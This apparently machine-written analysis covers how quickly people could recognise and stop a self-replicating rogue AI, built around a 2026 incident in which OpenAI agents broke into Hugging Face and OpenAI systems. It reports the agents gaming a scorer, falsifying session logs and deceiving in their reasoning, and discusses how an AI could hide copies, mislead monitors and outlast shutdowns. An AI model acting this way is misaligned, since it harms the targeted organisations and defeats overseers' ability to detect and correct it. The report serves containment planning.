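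The agents were also trying to pass a test. About 1,200 agents used a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from that group. OpenAI believes they went to Hugging Face to find solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Neither account involves an attempt to survive a shutdown or to escape from OpenAI permanently.

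The agents did little to avoid people's attention. They crashed Artifactory, the service they depended on, which brought in the responders on 5 July. An AI trying to stay hidden would presumably have used it more sparingly. The agents were careful in other respects. A Hugging Face employee said that every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. This limited the damage but also left fewer broken systems for people to notice.

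Recognising the next case could take more or less than eleven and a half days. It might take longer if the AI hides. But OpenAI calls this incident the first known case of its kind, and staff who have read about it may well believe the next alert sooner.

### How long intruders usually go unnoticed

Security firms have for years measured a similar delay, called dwell time, which is the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days in the investigations that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, carried out in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities.

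The industry's dwell-time figures are closer to a measure of how long it takes to get an alert than of recognition time, because dwell time ends when someone first finds evidence of the intruder. OpenAI's eleven and a half days lies between the two most recent medians, which makes its delay look ordinary. In June, however, the alert came little more than a day after the agents had taken over Artifactory, which is a very good result by the dwell-time measure. The other three weeks passed between having the evidence and acting on what it meant, a period that dwell time doesn't include.

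Mandiant's median probably understates how long intruders go undetected, because Mandiant can investigate an intrusion only after someone has discovered it, and the median therefore omits intruders nobody ever finds. In 48 percent of the 2025 cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from someone else.

The split between 14 and 122 days matters more for a rogue AI than the overall median does. Many criminals want money soon, and those who demand a ransom have to announce themselves, while spies want to stay in the network. According to Mandiant, the median rose largely because some intruders now settle in network equipment, such as routers, that usually lacks monitoring software. Brickstorm, a program used in such intrusions, went undetected for nearly 400 days. An AI that was secretly copying itself would have the same reasons as a spy to stay hidden, so four months may be a better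 comparison than two weeks. The comparison is rough, since a router can't run a large model, though it might hold the harness.

Attackers have become faster. Criminals who specialise in breaking into systems often pass their access to a second group that does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as signs of a serious intrusion. This rule might have stopped the run on 27 June, but it would also stop many harmless runs.

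### If the AI hides

The OpenAI agents took some steps towards the kind of log falsification in the Brown University scenario by working out how to make a session's record show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. All the cases they found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But the investigators could not rule out having missed more skilful falsifications, which would be harder to detect.

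OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues, unless its monitors read a separate record. If an AI can edit the only record of what it did, spending more time checking an alert against that record makes staff more confident of the wrong answer.

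The only evidence the agents left alone was their chains of thought, where they wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. OpenAI's estimate of an earlier warning depends on this openness. A model that expected people to read its reasoning, and wanted to mislead them, might write harmless-looking reasoning instead. Its developer would then have to rely on the kind of network alert that staff set aside in June.

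Outside the developer's own systems, an AI's activity can also look like ordinary crime. The agents used passwords that other people had already leaked online, and they stored their files with public services, as criminals do. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous AI system was attacking it, but didn't know whether someone was directing the system or which model it ran on. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an openly published one. It reported the attack to law enforcement and, according to The Decoder, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

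Victims of computer crime usually fix the vulnerability, change their passwords and call the police. Hugging Face did all of this and got the intruder out of its systems. But it couldn't affect the computers where the models were running, and six days later, on 19 July, agents at OpenAI were still attacking OpenAI's own systems. If victims mistake a rogue AI for human criminals, each may clean up its own systems well while nobody looks for the computers the AI runs on.

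Hugging Face's chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything it could sell, as Tom's Hardware reports. This suggested that the intruder was not a thief. An AI that had to pay for its own GPUs would not leave this clue, because it would also need money.

The amount of evidence also slows people down. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, some of them decoys. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. AI can therefore shorten recognition time too, but a defender without such a model at hand would have lost more time.

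Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's public admission, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For most of that time, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not its source, even though the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server turned up in its investigation. OpenAI, where the attack originated, was meanwhile asking whether it might be a victim. The two companies worked out what had happened within about a day of OpenAI's alert because both were willing to talk and had the same stolen credentials to compare.

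An AI that had spread to hijacked machines in several countries would be harder to trace. Each victim would see attacks coming from another victim's computer, and there might be no developer able or willing to identify the model as its own. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, and Kutscher warns that this leaves them unable to establish how a long-term intruder got in or how far it went. If an AI had been in their systems for longer than that, investigators might recognise it and still not know which other machines to switch off.

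## Who could order a shutdown, and how long would it take?

Once people have recognised a rogue AI, how fast they can respond depends mostly on whose machines it is using. A company can switch off its own computers without asking anyone. A government that wants to switch off somebody else's needs a law that allows it and, in the United States, probably a judge's approval. To act across borders, it needs other governments to agree, or it must be willing to act without them.

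### What a company can do on its own

OpenAI stopped the first runs less than six hours after the alert of 19 July 2026, and authorisation may have taken only minutes of that time. Carrying out the decision took ten days in all, even though the company was willing and owned the machines.

A data centre operator can act just as directly, by switching off a customer's machines or disconnecting their network cables. It has to know which machines to switch off and be willing to do so.

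Colgan and colleagues list four situations in which nobody at this level stops the AI. The developer may be unwilling to stop it for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the AI acts on its own. The AI may have turned the company's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people involved may not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. An outside order would help most when the developer is unwilling, because its staff could still carry out the order. It would help much less if the company had lost control of its systems, and not at all if officials were still arguing about whether there was an emergency.

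### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently lawfully stop an AI quickly by cutting its electricity, according to Colgan and colleagues. The obstacle is mainly legal. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the drafters of the grid's rules didn't foresee a need to disconnect an industrial site urgently, or imagine that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

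The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, which *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes as designed for wartime and sudden emergencies. The Trump administration has used them to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants, which is close to the opposite of cutting off a customer's power. In September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an emergency order that had kept a Michigan plant open. The court said the Energy Department had read "emergency" in a way that "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

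An AI breaking into hospitals would look much more like a sudden emergency than the planned closure of a power station does, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the department could act. But it makes improvising riskier, because an official who stretched the law to shut down a data centre could expect its owner to cite the ruling in court.

During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department asked data centres on the East Coast to switch to their backup generators, so that residents could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). A similar request would be no use against a rogue AI, because the computers would keep running.

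If private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut down a facility is to have a court order its operator to close it. The government could instead cut grid power, but Colgan and colleagues call that "at best a weak backstop". American judges can grant urgent temporary orders within days, and sometimes within hours, when the facts are clear. Here, government lawyers would first have to find a legal basis for the request and then persuade a judge that software in a particular building was out of control, perhaps while its owner presented clean logs as evidence that it wasn't. Heatmap notes that the process could take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere.

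Federal departments might also disagree about whether to shut a data centre down. In June 2026, the Justice Department intervened on the side of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres. The Defense Department called the site critical to national security, according to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*. If a rogue AI were running in a data centre like that, one department might ask a judge to close it while another argued for keeping it open.

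This analysis covers what officials can lawfully compel. They can also phone a utility or a data centre and ask for help, and a frightened manager might well agree. That would be by far the fastest route, but the manager would have to accept the legal risk of cutting off a paying customer on the basis of a phone call.

### What happened when officials rehearsed the decision

The White House would probably handle an attack spread across many sites. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a two-hour exercise that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis.

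In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

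The four runs had 50 participants. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the level of principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts.

In every run, the players wanted to know who had attacked before they chose a response, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which would call for rapid mobilisation to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. Against a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's immediate help to lock down networks. It would be very hard to get that close cooperation while mobilising against China.

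In two of the runs, the players also discussed the public's role but reached no consensus in either. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

A shutdown was among the first responses players turned to, but all four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a broad one. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, but had none, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. That list names whole sectors of the economy, so it gives little help in deciding what to shut down first.

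Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players called these "no-regret" responses and included isolating data centres that might be compromised. A committee could therefore order a narrow shutdown while investigators were still looking for the attacker, although it would need to know which data centres to suspect.

The script set the week between the exercise's two halves, so that week doesn't measure how long attribution takes. It is plausible, though, because Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July 2026 and didn't learn whose they were until 20 July, even though the developer was willing to tell it. The exercise provides even less evidence about authorisation time. The players had two hours in total, so they were bound to reach some kind of recommendation in that time, and they didn't have to draft an order, satisfy lawyers or find the right person at a utility on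 a Sunday.

One group warned that an AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Officials might be unable to trust the lines they used to give orders, which could delay any decision.

### When several governments have to agree

All four groups thought that responding to a rogue AI would need international cooperation, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place beforehand, because they expected setting one up during the crisis to be difficult.

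Gruetzemacher writes that responding to an AI that has entrenched itself around the world requires either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. He distinguishes automatic circuit-breakers, which he thinks authorities could install now with little political difficulty, from escalating measures against an AI that is deliberately resisting. The escalating measures need authorisation at the level of national security.

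That authorisation would also have to last. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities must eliminate the threat before they relax containment, or they will be back where they started. A government whose allies had consented to a two-day shutdown might have to ask them again on the third day, when the damage from the shutdown was obvious but the AI's presence still wasn't.

### Carrying out a power cut

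Proposals for new shutdown powers mostly address who should decide to stop a system. Colgan and colleagues consider this insufficient because it leaves out how anyone would carry out the decision. They identify five problems that could undermine an order to cut the power, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties like those described above.

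An order to cut power has to specify a place. In the Brown scenario, the AI runs on rented equipment in a shared data centre, so the electricity account is in the landlord's name. Investigators would have to trace the AI from its network activity to a customer, and from the customer to a building. Cutting power to that building would also affect every other tenant.

The computers may then stay on. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Two disturbances in Virginia fit the description. In July 2024, a transmission failure caused about 70 data centres to drop off the grid. In February 2025, about 40 switched abruptly to backup generators after a fault on a high-voltage line. Those 40 had been using more electricity than a million homes, according to *data center shutdowns spark grid* (2026), a blog's digest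 of news reports.

The equipment at those data centres protected the computers from trouble on the grid, as it was designed to. Nobody was trying to shut the sites down, but the equipment would presumably respond the same way if a government ordered their grid power cut. A reasonable guess is that a site could run for a day or more on its stored fuel, and much longer with regular deliveries, so an effective order would have to cover fuel deliveries too.

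Some data centres will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects whose main power supply is on site, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. Some of that capacity may never be built. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for one of the largest sites, Oracle's 2.5-gigawatt Project Jupiter, which could delay the project by years. At the sites that do get built, a utility could not cut the power, so someone would have to shut off the gas or enter the building.

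The grid also limits how abruptly anyone can disconnect many data centres at once. In both Virginia events, the lost demand was under 2,000 megawatts, and the regional grid operator, PJM Interconnection, coped. But operators had to cut supply quickly to avoid damage, and officials warn that a larger simultaneous drop could destabilise the grid. An order covering a whole region of data centres might have to proceed in stages, because disconnecting them all at once could cause the blackout that a targeted order was supposed to avoid.

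### Switching off the internet

If copies are running in many countries, cutting power at known sites won't stop them all. Vermeer examined options that the United States might, in theory, carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He considered three ways to shut down the internet, which could also work together.

The first targets routing. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, which use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. Routers use these announcements to decide where to send data. When a network withdraws its announcements, its neighbours no longer have a route to it, even though its cables and computers still work. If all the largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, withdrew theirs at nearly the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable.

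The withdrawal itself could be quick, but someone would have to control nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once. There is no official list of them, and most are probably outside the United States. The U.S. government might be able to cut the country off from the rest of the world, but that would not stop a global AI. Monitoring systems would detect such a large anomaly and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks. Vermeer considers an attack on a newer security layer for BGP. That layer relies on five regional registries and could offer a more central point of control, but few networks have adopted it.

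The second method targets the domain name system (DNS), which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks this might be the easier option, although the operators would have to shut down nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world.

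The effect would also be delayed, because many intermediate servers store earlier answers and would keep using them until they expired. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after about a day. Even then, data could travel to any computer whose numerical address the sender knew. People rely on names because they can't remember the numbers, but an AI could keep a list of them, so the shutdown might disrupt the defenders more than the AI.

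The third method is to disconnect the equipment physically. Networks pass traffic to one another in buildings called internet exchange points, of which over 1,000 are active. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of the traffic between continents, and more than 600 are active or planned. Vermeer judges it physically impossible to disconnect everything in any useful time, because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement.

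A partial shutdown is more realistic. A few exchanges carry a disproportionate share of traffic, so disabling the top 10 to 20, along with key groups of cables, would probably disrupt a large majority of it. Satellites, domestic links and the private cables of large technology companies would remain. Losing the fastest links would seriously hinder an AI that has to move its weights, but would matter far less to one that moves only its harness.

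Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate and plan beforehand, since his analysis covers only what one country might do in a hurry. Measures that look hopeless on that assumption could become feasible if network operators and other governments already knew what to do.

### Last resorts

Vermeer concludes that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. It would risk nuclear retaliation, and nobody knows how much equipment it would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse inside by a factor of ten, and large computing facilities may be well protected in this way. The attack also wouldn't be instantaneous, because the atmosphere needs to recover between explosions and nobody knows how long that takes.

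He rates specialised counter-AI tools as relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. One type, "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers, and people might lose control of them too.

A hunter/killer AI could have one advantage over a rogue AI: its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find hardware wherever it could. A broad shutdown could take those data centres away from the defenders, which complicates the case for ordering one. Officials who hoped to use a hunter/killer AI would need to decide which computers to keep on before they ordered the rest off.

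### Estimated times

In the table, "evidence" means something that has happened, and "estimate" means a figure from a named source. Everything else is a guess at the order of magnitude.

| Measure | Authorisation time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops its own model | Under 6 hours, including recognition (evidence: OpenAI, one case) | Hours for the first runs, 10 days for the last version (evidence: same case) |
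| Data centre operator closes a site voluntarily | Minutes to hours (guess) | Minutes to hours (guess) |
| Data centre operator closes a site under a court order | Days to weeks (guess) | Hours (guess) |
| Utility cuts a site's grid power under a court order | Days to weeks (guess) | Minutes to disconnect (guess), but generators can keep the computers on (evidence: Virginia), perhaps for a day or more (guess) |
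| Carriers cut a site's network links under compulsion | Days to weeks (guess) | Hours to days (guess) |
| Operators shut down the DNS root servers | Days to weeks, with three other countries involved (guess) | About a day until most lookups fail (estimate: Vermeer) |
| Tier 1 providers withdraw their routes | Weeks or longer (guess) | Hours (guess) |
| Crews disconnect the main exchange points and cables | Weeks or longer (guess) | Days to weeks, and never complete (guess) |
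| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Hours to days (guess) | Hours or longer, because of the pauses between explosions (guess) |
| Counter-AI tools | Unknown | Unknown, since the tools are still speculative |

The guesses for court orders depend on government lawyers finding a usable law and the judge treating the case as urgent. If the owner appealed and a higher court suspended the order, a shutdown could take months instead of weeks. The figures for measures that need foreign consent are the least certain and could be too high or too low. Foreign governments might agree in an afternoon if their own hospitals were failing, or never if they suspected an American trick.

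## How late can a shutdown come and still work?

An eleven-day response is fast enough against an AI that doubles its copies every week but far too slow against one that doubles them every hour. A simple exponential growth model covers the cases in between. It assumes that all copies are alike and that the rate of copying is constant, neither of which would be quite true of a real outbreak.

### The containment window as a formula

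Suppose an AI starts with N0 running copies and their number doubles every d days. After t days there are

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

copies, where t/d is the number of doublings that fit into the time. Suppose also that a shutdown can deal with at most M copies, because responders can reach only so many machines. The window closes when the number of copies passes M, so

containment window = d × log2(M/N0)

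The term log2(M/N0) is the number of doublings needed to get from N0 copies to M. Getting from one copy to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, so responders have about five days if the number of copies doubles every 12 hours.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026, and roughly eleven days passed before OpenAI received the alert that made it stop them. In that time, one copy of an AI would become about 45 if the number of copies doubled every two days, and about four million if it doubled every 12 hours. Only the delay comes from the incident; the copying is hypothetical.

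Four million copies would also need enough suitable machines to run on. If the AI can never take over more than V machines, each with one copy, the curve flattens out:

N(t) = V ÷ (1 + (V/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

With V at 100,000 and a doubling time of 12 hours, the AI has about 98,000 copies after eleven days instead of four million. If V is smaller than M, a shutdown never comes too late, because the AI runs out of machines before it has more copies than a shutdown can handle. Nobody knows what V would be. One guess, from a discussion of *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario of a worldwide outbreak, is a few million at most for a large model of roughly human ability.

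The table gives the containment window for an AI that starts from one copy and still has plenty of free machines.

| Doubling time | Shutdown can handle 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 hours | 1.7 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| 2 days | 6.6 days | 20 days | 40 days |

An eleven-day response would be fast enough in only two of these nine cases, both with a doubling time of two days. The doubling time matters more than the reach of the shutdown. Raising the number of copies a shutdown can handle from 1,000 to a million only doubles the window, while quadrupling the doubling time quadruples it.

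Officials could use the same arithmetic to decide whether to wait for a broader measure. If the broader measure would reach ten times as many copies, waiting makes sense only if the extra delay is shorter than 3.3 doubling times. That is almost a week if the number of copies doubles every two days, which might be enough time to get a court order. If it doubles every hour, the limit is little more than three hours, and responders would do better to immediately switch off whatever they can reach.

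All of this depends on the AI starting small. An AI that escaped with 1,000 copies running would have skipped the first ten doublings, and a shutdown that could handle only 1,000 copies would already be too late.

### When some copies survive

If a fraction f of the copies survives a shutdown and can start copying again, the population returns to its earlier size after

recovery time = d × log2(1/f)

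If 1 percent of the copies survive a shutdown and their number doubles every 12 hours, they return to their earlier number in about 3.3 days. Cutting the survivors to 0.1 percent adds another 1.7 days. The delay depends only on the surviving fraction and the doubling time, so it is the same whether there were ten thousand copies before the shutdown or ten million.

The chance of eliminating every copy depends heavily on how many exist at the time of shutdown. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others. A shutdown would then have a 64 percent chance of eliminating all 45 copies in the slower example. With 1,000 copies, the chance falls to about one in 23,000. An early shutdown could therefore end the incident, while an equally thorough one a few days later would almost certainly only postpone it.

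Defenders could also repeat the operation. The population shrinks over time as long as each sweep comes before it has recovered from the last. In the example with four million copies, if defenders sweep every two days and miss 1 percent each time, the seventh sweep, twelve days after the first, would bring the expected number of copies below one. That assumes the seventh sweep works as well as the first and that the public will tolerate all seven.

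The alternative is to keep the infrastructure off until no surviving AI can restart. Gruetzemacher describes an intermediate option, in which authorities restore electricity but keep networks and consumer devices disconnected. He also suggests bringing computers back in a "safe mode" that allows only diagnosis until someone has checked them. The surest method would be to replace the network and computing equipment, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the incident had already come close to threatening human survival. A surviving AI would probably stay hidden in the meantime, which would make it very tempting to switch everything back on.

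### Removing copies or slowing them down

Cutting network links may leave every existing copy running, but it makes new ones harder to produce, which lengthens d. In the formulas, this can gain more time than removing copies. Removing 99 percent of the copies of an AI that doubles every 12 hours provides a one-time gain of 3.3 days. Slowing the same AI by a factor of ten raises its doubling time to five days, so the next ten doublings take 50 days instead of five. Doing both is better still, because the surviving 1 percent then need about 33 days to grow back to the original number.

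*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) discusses throttling, a milder measure than shutdown, in which a computer limits how often it contacts machines it hasn't contacted before. If every computer did this, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, and most ordinary traffic would hardly suffer. The worms would still spread exponentially, so throttling only gives defenders more time to do something else.

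Slowing the connection of an AI that carries its own weights might not slow its spread by the same factor. If making a copy takes an hour, with 16 minutes spent transferring a 119-gigabyte file and 44 minutes spent breaking in and installing itself, a connection ten times slower would raise the total to only about three hours and 24 minutes. Cutting a link completely has a stronger effect, but only on copying across that link. Copies inside a large data centre could keep spreading from machine to machine. Unlike deleting a copy, cutting a link helps only until the link is restored.

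### What simulated worms required

*Internet Quarantine* is mainly about how quickly and how widely a defence must act to stop a worm. Moore and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and instantly infected any vulnerable machine it hit. These figures imply that the number of infected machines would initially double about every 14 minutes.

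The researchers ran each case at least 100 times and judged a defence by the infection level that 95 percent of the runs did not exceed. A worm that happens to hit a few vulnerable machines early spreads much faster than average. After four hours with no defence, the worm had infected 55 percent of the vulnerable machines on average, but the level that 95 percent of runs did not exceed was 80 percent.

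They compared blacklisting, in which computers ignore all traffic from addresses known to be infected, with content filtering, in which computers drop any traffic that contains the worm's recognisable code. The reaction time included detecting an infection, passing on the warning and activating the defence, but no separate allowance for a human decision.

If every computer took part, blacklisting kept the Code Red-like worm to 1 percent of vulnerable machines over 24 hours, as long as the reaction time was under 20 minutes. Content filtering achieved the same result with a reaction time of two hours. To keep infections to 10 percent against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, the reaction had to come within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

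The 20-minute limit is roughly the average time an infected machine needed to find its next victim. If others block each infected machine sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. For any exponential spread of this kind, the limit is 1.44 times the doubling time. If the number of copies of an AI doubled every 12 hours, defenders would have to disable each new copy within about 17 hours.

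Filtering allows more delay because one good description of the worm blocks every copy. The two-hour limit equals almost nine doublings, which would take the same AI a little over four days. But Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm keeps changing its code, filtering may be no better than blacklisting. An AI that devises a new attack for each target would closely resemble such a worm, so 17 hours per copy is probably the more realistic standard. Defenders might still recognise the weights file, which is the same for every copy, unless the AI encrypted it before sending.

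Coverage mattered as much as speed. Moore and colleagues repeated the simulation on a map of the internet from July 2001, with content filtering and a two-hour reaction time. The worm could still reach over 25 percent of vulnerable machines when three quarters of customer networks filtered their own traffic, but it reached less than 5 percent when the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that passed through them.

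A defence at the top 100 providers could not contain the worm that tried 100 addresses a second. Those providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but even if the defence reacted in under a second, the worm could infect at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines through the remaining paths. The paper concludes that a defence must start automatically within minutes and cover nearly all paths.

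If an AI spread over hours or days, there would be more time to shut down infrastructure, and the shutdown could work with more gaps. For a worm that picks targets at random, blocking 90 percent of paths makes the doubling time roughly ten times as long. A doubling time of 14 minutes becomes a little over two hours, which is still disastrous within a day, but one of 12 hours becomes five days. An AI that looked for open paths instead of picking targets at random would lose less speed. The internet has also changed greatly since 2001, so the provider counts are not a usable target today.

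### An exercise in which the shutdown came too late

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher, describes on the forum LessWrong a tabletop exercise in Washington whose players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The exercise followed *AI 2027*, a published scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI went rogue conspicuously, which gave the players about as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. They agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but locking everything down took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably find a way to win. They had also switched off every other AI that might have competed with it.

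A few months is longer than any window in the table. But the players lost because a handful of copies escaped the shutdown, and even one might have been enough. The copies hadn't become too numerous, since only a few computers were involved. A faster shutdown would have helped only if it had come before the AI found places to hide those copies.

Krueger's exercise is weak evidence about how a real shutdown would go. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes another session based on *AI 2027*, played by about a dozen people around a table. One played the President, one the entire AI safety community and one the rogue AI, with instructions to put its own survival first. Dice decided some of the outcomes. If Krueger's session worked similarly, the months of delay and the AI's escape reflect what the players and organisers found plausible, and some luck. The result is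 still a useful warning to planners that a shutdown can look complete but fail.

### Where the formula is too simple

The doubling time would not stay constant. In one series of tests by Air and colleagues, the success rate fell from 19 percent on the first hop to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third, which would roughly triple the doubling time. Each hop had a different kind of target, so the fall may reflect harder targets rather than a general slowdown. Growth could also speed up, for instance if the AI obtained a better model and replaced its older copies with it.

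Chance matters most while there are few copies. With a 33 percent success rate, a lone copy has about a 30 percent chance of failing three times in a row. Each failure gives defenders another opportunity to find it, and if they stop the outbreak at this stage, it never grows large enough to follow the formula's smooth curve.

Some copies may also hide better than others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that replication combined with adaptation creates evolutionary pressure, so that copies that evade detection replace those that don't. A shutdown would speed this up. Suppose 1 percent of a million copies are well hidden and a shutdown catches all the others. If the 10,000 survivors pass on their methods, the same shutdown could catch almost none of their descendants, in which case the plan to finish off the AI in seven sweeps would fail at the second.

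Some copies are also more dangerous than others. Barnett notes that some systems able to replicate might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments can't remove every copy without closing most data centres, which they consider economically impossible, so they pursue the most destructive copies first. And if a hundred harnesses depend on one model server, switching off that server disables them all, so M is larger than the number of machines suggests.

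Responders would not know most of these quantities during an emergency. They could estimate the doubling time from two counts. If they found 20 infected machines on Monday and 80 on Wednesday, the number would seem to be doubling daily. But the count might be rising only because the searchers were getting better. Barnett warns that governments may not notice when they pass the point at which they can no longer restrain AI. The end of the containment window could be just as hard to notice, because responders would know only about the copies they had found.

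### If the AI spreads before the first alert

A capable AI could avoid the race by spreading quietly. If it doubled once a day and nobody noticed for 30 days, thirty doublings from a single copy would produce about a billion copies, far more than the available hardware could run. The AI would therefore have run out of machines to spread to well before the first alert, and it would make little difference whether people then took an hour or a week to respond. It wouldn't even need to fill every machine, because a few well-hidden copies, left idle until the shutdown ended, would be enough for it to survive.

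An AI could spend weeks identifying weakly defended GPU servers without copying itself, then take over many of them in one night. Defenders watching for copies would see nothing until that night. In Mandiant's figures, espionage intrusions go undetected for a median of four months, which would be more than enough time for this preparation. The idea is older than AI agents. Moore and colleagues mention proposals for "surreptitious worms" that hide in existing traffic, and for worms that scout their targets beforehand.

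The argument is strong if the AI is good at hiding, but hiding makes fast growth harder. Suppose each attempted break-in has a 1 percent chance of being noticed and a 33 percent chance of succeeding. Making 100 copies then takes about 300 attempts, and the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 5 percent. Making five copies takes about 15 attempts, which go unnoticed 86 percent of the time. If the chance of being noticed were 0.1 percent per attempt, the AI would have a 74 percent chance of making 100 copies unnoticed. So a moderately stealthy AI could hide a few copies but would struggle to build a large population in secret. However, people who notice a break-in may still mistake it for ordinary crime.

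Early or less capable systems may not be stealthy enough even for that. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The findings offer outsiders limited reassurance because the companies could redact material and withdraw without public notice. They also concern agents inside AI companies, and hiding on a stranger's neglected server could be easier.

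Response speed therefore matters most for an AI that can copy itself but can't yet hide that it is doing so. The agents that crashed OpenAI's software service in July were no better at hiding their activity. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months of its spring assessment, so people may not be able to count on an easily noticed first escape for long.

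## What does a false alarm cost, and how sure must one be before acting?

People who want to stop a rogue AI early have to act on incomplete evidence, so they will sometimes shut down infrastructure when no AI is out of control. How many of these mistakes they can accept depends on how much harm each one does. Nobody has yet switched off a country's data centres to stop an AI, but faulty software, cloud failures and governments have all taken large parts of the digital economy offline.

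### What comparable outages cost

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), an analysis by Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, estimates that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. The failure disrupted 124 of them, including every airline on the list, and they lost an average of about $44 million each.

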